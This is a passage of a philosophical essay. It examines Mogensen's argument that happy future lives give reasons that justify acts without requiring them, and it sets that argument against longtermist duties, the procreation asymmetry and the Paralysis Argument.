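Mogensen thinks Hiroko's case is, if anything, too favourable to longtermists. We tend to think of a blind child as having less than a normal human being. Hallvard Lillehammer points out that people react differently when the worse-off child would be normal. Suppose Hiroko's child will have ordinary senses if she conceives now and extraordinary ones if she waits. Most of us don't think she has to wait, even if the second child would have a better life.

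Boonin points out that many people think Hiroko ought to wait if the child she would conceive now would be so severely impaired that their mental abilities were no different from a horse's. Yet nobody thinks that a person has to have a child with normal mental abilities instead of breeding a horse. Our intuitions seem to depend on what is normal for the species. Mogensen doubts that any standard of normality could be morally important enough to justify them, which gives us some reason to distrust the intuition that Hiroko ought to wait. He admits that one could instead, like Julian Savulescu, distrust the intuition that parents needn't choose a child with extraordinary abilities.

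People in the far future will probably be richer and healthier than we are. Mogensen therefore expects that most improvements to average well-being would replace people at or above the normal level with people who are even better off, and these are the cases in which a duty to create the happier person seems least plausible. This is reasonable when the choice is whether to make a prosperous world slightly happier. It's less persuasive if the alternative is a tyranny lasting thousands of years, since its subjects might live far below any level we would call normal.

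As Aaron (2023) points out in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, Harman counts a state as bad only if it is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for the species. Her account therefore doesn't help longtermists argue for improving lives above that level. If two possible people would both live for fifty healthy years but one would be much happier, her account gives us no reason to create the happier one.

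Aaron proposes that we have a reason to prevent people from falling short of how good a human life can be. Someone who dies at thirty falls further short than someone who dies at seventy. The reason also applies to people who are better off than normal, because their lives could usually be better still. However, Aaron gives less weight to levels of well-being that humans are unlikely to reach, so the reason weakens as lives improve. His proposal also gives Hiroko only a reason to wait, which Mogensen already accepts that she has.

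Mogensen returned to the question in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good. He imagined a choice between creating someone who would live to 80 and someone else who would die at 30 because of a congenital condition. He agreed that the longer life would be better, but was inclined to think it wouldn't be wrong to choose the shorter one. He said this view was "a lot more controversial" than denying a duty to create happy people in the first place, and that he was perhaps unusually sympathetic to it. His example makes the view harder to accept than it needs to be, since 30 years is far shorter than the lifespan we consider normal. If the choice were between lives of 80 and 130 years, fewer people would insist that we had to choose the longer one.

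## How an outcome can be best without being required

We can explain why we ought to free Jones by comparing his claim with the viewers' much weaker ones. Hiroko's case needs a different explanation, because nobody has a claim that counts against her waiting. Mogensen looks for that explanation in how value, reasons and obligations are connected.

### From value to obligation

On a simple picture of morality, three links lead from value to obligation:

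1. If an outcome is morally valuable, we have a moral reason to bring it about, and the strength of the reason is proportional to the value.
2. If no strong enough reason favours doing something else, we morally ought to bring the outcome about.
3. If we morally ought to bring it about, we have an obligation to do so.

This picture makes the Stakes Principle attractive. If our reason to improve the future grows with the value at stake, it will outweigh any fixed reason against doing so if the stakes are high enough, and we will then be obligated to act. To resist this conclusion, we have to reject at least one step in this argument.

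The philosopher Michael Tooley rejects the first link. He accepts that adding happy people makes the world better, but denies that this gives us a moral reason to add them. He thinks any moral reason for an act tends to make the act obligatory, so accepting this one would commit him to a duty to have happy children. Mogensen thinks it is more plausible to accept the reason and reject one of the other links.

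Jonathan Dancy rejects the second link. He believes there are "enticing" reasons, which make an option attractive but never make it something we ought to do, even if there is no reason against it. They usually concern what would be fun or exciting. Dancy seems to think that moral reasons are never like this, but Mogensen suggests that our reasons to do people small favours might be.

John Broome thinks we are not always obligated to do what we ought to do. If you have never eaten a mangosteen, he says, you ought to try one because they are delicious, but it would be an exaggeration to say you had an obligation to. The example may work only because we rarely speak of obligations when just a person's own interests are at stake. Mogensen would need some *moral* reasons that also make it true that we ought to do something without obligating us to do it.

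Far more is at stake in the welfare of trillions of people than in small favours or tropical fruit. Enticing reasons are supposed to be too slight to support an "ought", but reasons to improve the far future seem much weightier. Mogensen therefore needs to explain how a reason can be very strong without creating a duty.

### Two kinds of strength

Mogensen takes his explanation from Joshua Gert (2003), who argues in *Requiring and justifying* that a reason has two separate kinds of strength. Its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and its requiring strength is its power to make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

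The case of the lunch promise, the risky rescue and the video games shows why we might need to give reasons two kinds of strength. Suppose each reason had only one. Since you may break the promise in order to attempt the rescue, the reason for the rescue would have to be at least as strong as the reason to keep the promise. Since you may also play games instead of attempting the rescue, the reason to play games would have to be at least as strong as the reason for the rescue. It would follow that you may break your promise in order to play games, which is false.

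With two kinds of strength, the puzzle disappears. Suppose you may choose one option over another if its justifying strength is at least as great as the other's requiring strength. Some made-up figures give the right results:

| Option | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the rescue | 100 | 5 |
| Keep the promise | 20 | 20 |
| Play video games | 10 | 0 |

The rescue can justify breaking the promise, because 100 is more than 20. Playing games is permissible when the alternative is the rescue, because 10 is more than 5, but not when the alternative is keeping the promise, because 10 is less than 20.

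Pummer understands the rescue differently, as a case where a stranger's life gives us a strong requiring reason, but the sacrifice involved in saving it can give us a separate reason that permits us not to. You would have to press a button to stop a boulder from crushing a stranger, but you could refuse to put your legs in its path, even if nothing else would stop it. On this account, you may stay at home only because the rescue is dangerous. But waiting isn't dangerous for Hiroko, so to explain her case we need a reason that doesn't create a duty even when we can act on it without sacrifice.

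Mogensen finds a better example, self-interest, in Gert's earlier work. Your own interests can justify not helping someone else, but morality rarely, if ever, requires you to pursue them, even if you have nothing else worthwhile to do. Mogensen calls reasons like this "purely justifying". If such reasons exist, either the second or the third link is false, though he doesn't think we can say which.

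Self-interest is an imperfect comparison. Perhaps you may neglect your own interests because they are yours, and a child's interests aren't Hiroko's to neglect. The example makes it easier to believe in purely justifying reasons, but we still need cases like Hiroko's to decide whether the happiness of possible people provides them.

Some philosophers doubt that reasons have two kinds of weight. Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues that the distinction is "not in good standing". Mogensen introduces a reason's weight by the conditions under which an act becomes required or permitted, but Berker objects that we can't define weight this way. He also objects that theories about how the two kinds of weight combine have very implausible implications in particular cases. If Berker is right, Hiroko might still be permitted to conceive now, but Mogensen would need another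 explanation of why.

### Good lives and bad lives

Mogensen proposes the Non-Requiring View, which holds that additional lives worth living are good, and that the better they are, the better the outcome. The fact that an act would create such a life is a purely justifying reason for the act. It has no requiring strength, and its justifying strength is proportional to how good the life would be.

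This would explain why Hiroko has more reason to wait but no obligation to. It would also explain two common beliefs about a couple who know that any child of theirs would be happy. The first is that they have no duty to conceive a child. The second is that they may conceive one even if this will burden them, their existing children or the environment. If a happy life gave us no reason to create it, the first belief would be easy to explain, but it would be less clear what justified imposing the burdens.

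Southan points out that Hiroko might sometimes be justified in having a child only if she has the happier one. Suppose that having any child would mean breaking promises with a requiring strength of 30. The very happy child's life, with a justifying strength of 80, would make this permissible, but the mildly happy child's life, with a justifying strength of 20, would not. Hiroko could then have either the very happy child or no child.

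Most people think it would be wrong for a couple to conceive a child whose life would be full of suffering, so the view must be expanded to give the badness of a life some requiring strength. Mogensen calls the expanded view the Non-Requiring View+. On this view, we have requiring reasons against creating lives that are not worth living, but still only justifying reasons for creating lives that are worth living.

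This is one form of the procreation asymmetry. Mogensen observes in *Do not go gentle* that the asymmetry can be about moral reasons, obligations or value. Here it is only about obligations, since happy lives still make the world better and give us moral reasons to create them. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* similarly limits the asymmetry to requiring reasons.

Mogensen adopts the asymmetry because it fits our intuitions, but doesn't say what makes it true. Pummer's explanation is that a miserable person would have a complaint against being created, which gives us a requiring reason, whereas a happy person would have grounds for gratitude, which gives us only a permitting one. This explanation will appeal mainly to people who already think an act can be wrong only if some particular person could object to it.

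### Why humanity may continue

Mogensen compares his theory with one that Jeff McMahan considers and rejects. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2012), McMahan thinks that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than never existing. He distinguishes two ways the benefits in a new life might matter. They have "reason-giving weight" if they give us a reason to create the person, and "canceling weight" if they make up for the harms the same person will suffer. If they had only canceling weight, we could permissibly have happy children but would have no reason to have them for their own sake. McMahan thinks this is close to what most people believe.

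He rejects it because of a case much like Hiroko's. Suppose you can create someone who will live happily to 80 or someone else who will live equally happily to 60. In each life the benefits already more than cancel the harms, so the extra twenty years have no harms left to cancel. Yet we seem to have a reason to create the person who will live longer. On the Non-Requiring View+, we do have this reason, but it isn't a requiring one.

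McMahan also finds it puzzling that we could have no reason to create a happy person, yet gain a reason to choose the happier of two possible people once we decide on a whim to create someone. Mogensen avoids this puzzle too, since on his view there was a reason all along.

The most important difference between the theories is whether they permit us to let humanity continue. If people keep having children, some of those children will almost certainly have terrible genetic diseases that fill their lives with suffering. On the theory McMahan considers, other people's happiness can't cancel this suffering, because a benefit can cancel only harms to the person who receives it. We would also have no reason to create the happy people. Mogensen argues that the theory would then require us to end all sentient life, or at least to greatly reduce the future population. On his own theory, the goodness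 of some people's lives can justify acts that also lead to bad lives for others, so we are permitted to let humanity continue.

But he doesn't say how much happiness it takes to justify another person's misery. Many people would think it wrong to create someone with sixty happy years if this meant also creating someone who would suffer for six months and then die. Pummer thinks it would be permissible to create billions of very happy people along with one person whose life would be slightly worse than nothing, and suspects that the same is true even if that person would suffer for sixty years. But he doubts that any number of *barely* happy people could justify so much suffering. If he is right, we can't justify continuing the human race just by showing that its future will contain more good than bad; we would need to show that enough people will have very good lives.

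### What we still owe the future

The theory implies that we have no duty to replace good lives in the far future with even better ones. Mogensen doesn't work out all of its other implications, but we can infer some of them.

Working for the far future might justify us in setting other duties aside. Southan suggests that improving it has enormous justifying strength, perhaps enough to let us neglect people alive now. But if we choose not to work for the future, we lose this excuse. Someone might be justified in ignoring a famine appeal to fund research on preventing pandemics, but not to spend the money on a holiday.

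This permission needs limits. Almost everything we do changes who will exist, so even breaking a lunch date will lead to the existence of countless people with good lives. If each of those lives counted in full towards justifying the act, we could justify almost anything. Pummer avoids this by counting only the difference in happiness between two options, and Mogensen needs a similar restriction. Even then, the difference could be large enough to justify serious wrongs against people alive today. Mogensen could say that justifying reasons don't always add up across people, just as the viewers' enjoyment doesn't add up to a duty to leave Jones where he is. Otherwise, his theory will permit other people to sacrifice us for the future, even though it doesn't require us to sacrifice the present.

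We may also have a duty to prevent miserable lives in the far future. On the Non-Requiring View+, we have requiring reasons to prevent such lives, and a very bad future could contain trillions of them. A version of the stakes-sensitivity argument limited to avoiding terrible futures, rather than making good ones better, might therefore succeed.

How far this duty extends depends on whether we count the suffering in lives that are good overall. For Mogensen, requiring reasons come only from lives that aren't worth living, while for Pummer they come from any suffering. Suppose we can create Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Pummer thinks it would be wrong to create Amy, but Mogensen's theory permits it. This difference makes Greaves and MacAskill's objection about climate change more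 serious for Mogensen. Pummer can say that we must cut emissions to spare future people suffering, even if their lives would be worth living. Mogensen would have to base the duty on people who will exist whatever we do, on lives that aren't worth living, or on something other than welfare.

Finally, nothing in the argument affects our duty to protect people alive now from a catastrophe. A pandemic that killed everyone would be worse for eight billion existing people, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. But this duty alone may not support the projects that longtermists favour. If we count only people alive now, Greaves and MacAskill's $250 billion of healthcare spending, with its one-in-2.2-million effect on the risk of extinction, saves

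8,000,000,000 ÷ 2,200,000 ≈ 3,600

lives in expectation, or about $70 million per life. On their figures, bednets save a life for about $4,000. The comparison ignores smaller disasters that better healthcare would prevent, and there may be cheaper ways to reduce the risk. Still, without the value of future generations, the case for this particular project is much weaker.

### Asking for more than duty

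Chappell thinks we shouldn't be so concerned with duty. A good person deciding how to use their money or their career asks which option is most worth choosing, all things considered, and not just how little they can do without acting wrongly. For that purpose, it would be a mistake to ignore a reason because it has no requiring strength. Chappell also doubts that philosophers all mean the same thing when they call an act "required".

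Unruh, who thinks our duty to help others is limited, anticipates this reply. She says that if helping the present and helping the future both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the stakes make. Chappell answers that the stakes affect which is more worth doing. Many people assume that we have more reason to help those alive today, and longtermists would have shown that this is false.

For donors who want to do as much good as they can, this preserves most of the practical importance of longtermism. Mogensen could accept much of it. He says that working for the future may be "in the service of the highest good". He also says that perhaps Hiroko *ought* to wait but has no obligation to, which would be true if the third link were the one that fails. But deontic longtermism is a claim about what we ought to do, so if "ought" doesn't imply obligation, deontic longtermism and the Non-Requiring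 View could both be true.

Chappell's reply concedes that longtermism might guide our choices without giving us a duty. Someone who fulfilled their other duties and ignored the far future would be making a worse choice, but they wouldn't be acting wrongly. It would also be harder to justify forcing people to contribute through taxes. Chappell doesn't think we have to concede this much, given what he says about the drowning person and the genocide. His reply also still relies on the first link, because it assumes that greater value makes an option more worth choosing. Those who would free Jones however many people were watching could deny that this is always true.

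### A demanding conclusion from constraints on harm

Mogensen has also helped develop an opposing argument. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from the constraints on harm that people usually cite against consequentialism. Even a drive to the supermarket can change who will be born. Some of the people who exist because of your trip will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. Over time, you may be responsible for thousands or even millions of deaths, and for saving about as many lives.

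A consequentialist can say that these unknown harms and benefits cancel out in expectation. But most non-consequentialists think that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than reasons to benefit people. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll a low number you save a life, if you roll a high number you kill someone, and you receive a dollar either way. Suppose the two results are equally likely and killing counts twice as much as saving. The expected moral value of rolling, measured in lives saved, is then

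0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5,

and a dollar doesn't make up for that. Driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice again and again. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible, perhaps by sitting still at home.

The non-identity problem doesn't block this argument. Your trip causes new people to exist, but for a long time most of the people they harm would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by your trip also owed their existence to it.

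They think the conclusion is absurd, and that the most promising way for non-consequentialists to avoid it is to work for the far future. The expected benefits of an act aimed at improving the very long term may be great enough to outweigh the harms it will accidentally cause, unlike the benefits of buying milk. But this justifies only acts aimed at the long term, so we would have to devote our whole lives to improving the long term.

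The argument doesn't need the Stakes Principle. Constraints rule out ordinary life here because they keep their full force. MacAskill and Mogensen need only the weaker assumption that a large enough expected benefit can justify an act that risks doing harm. This is compatible with the Non-Requiring View, because the expected benefit to the future could justify our acts without requiring them. Strictly speaking, we would have no duty to improve the far future, because we could sit still instead, but anyone unwilling to sit still would have to live almost as though they had that duty.

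MacAskill and Mogensen acknowledge that non-consequentialists can also escape the argument by revising their view of harm, for example by saying that driving to the supermarket is permissible because it doesn't make anyone's prospects worse. They reply with the case of an ambulance that can't brake for a pedestrian if stopping would kill more people on board. Everyone in a town might be safer if the town bought it, but buying it still seems wrong. One could agree but think shopping is different, because the town knows how its ambulance will kill people, while the shopper has no idea what their trip will lead to. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that we can draw a morally important line between foreseeable and unforeseeable harms. But most of us are far more confident that we may go out to buy milk than we are in any theory of harm, so we have more reason to revise the theory than to devote our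 lives to the far future.
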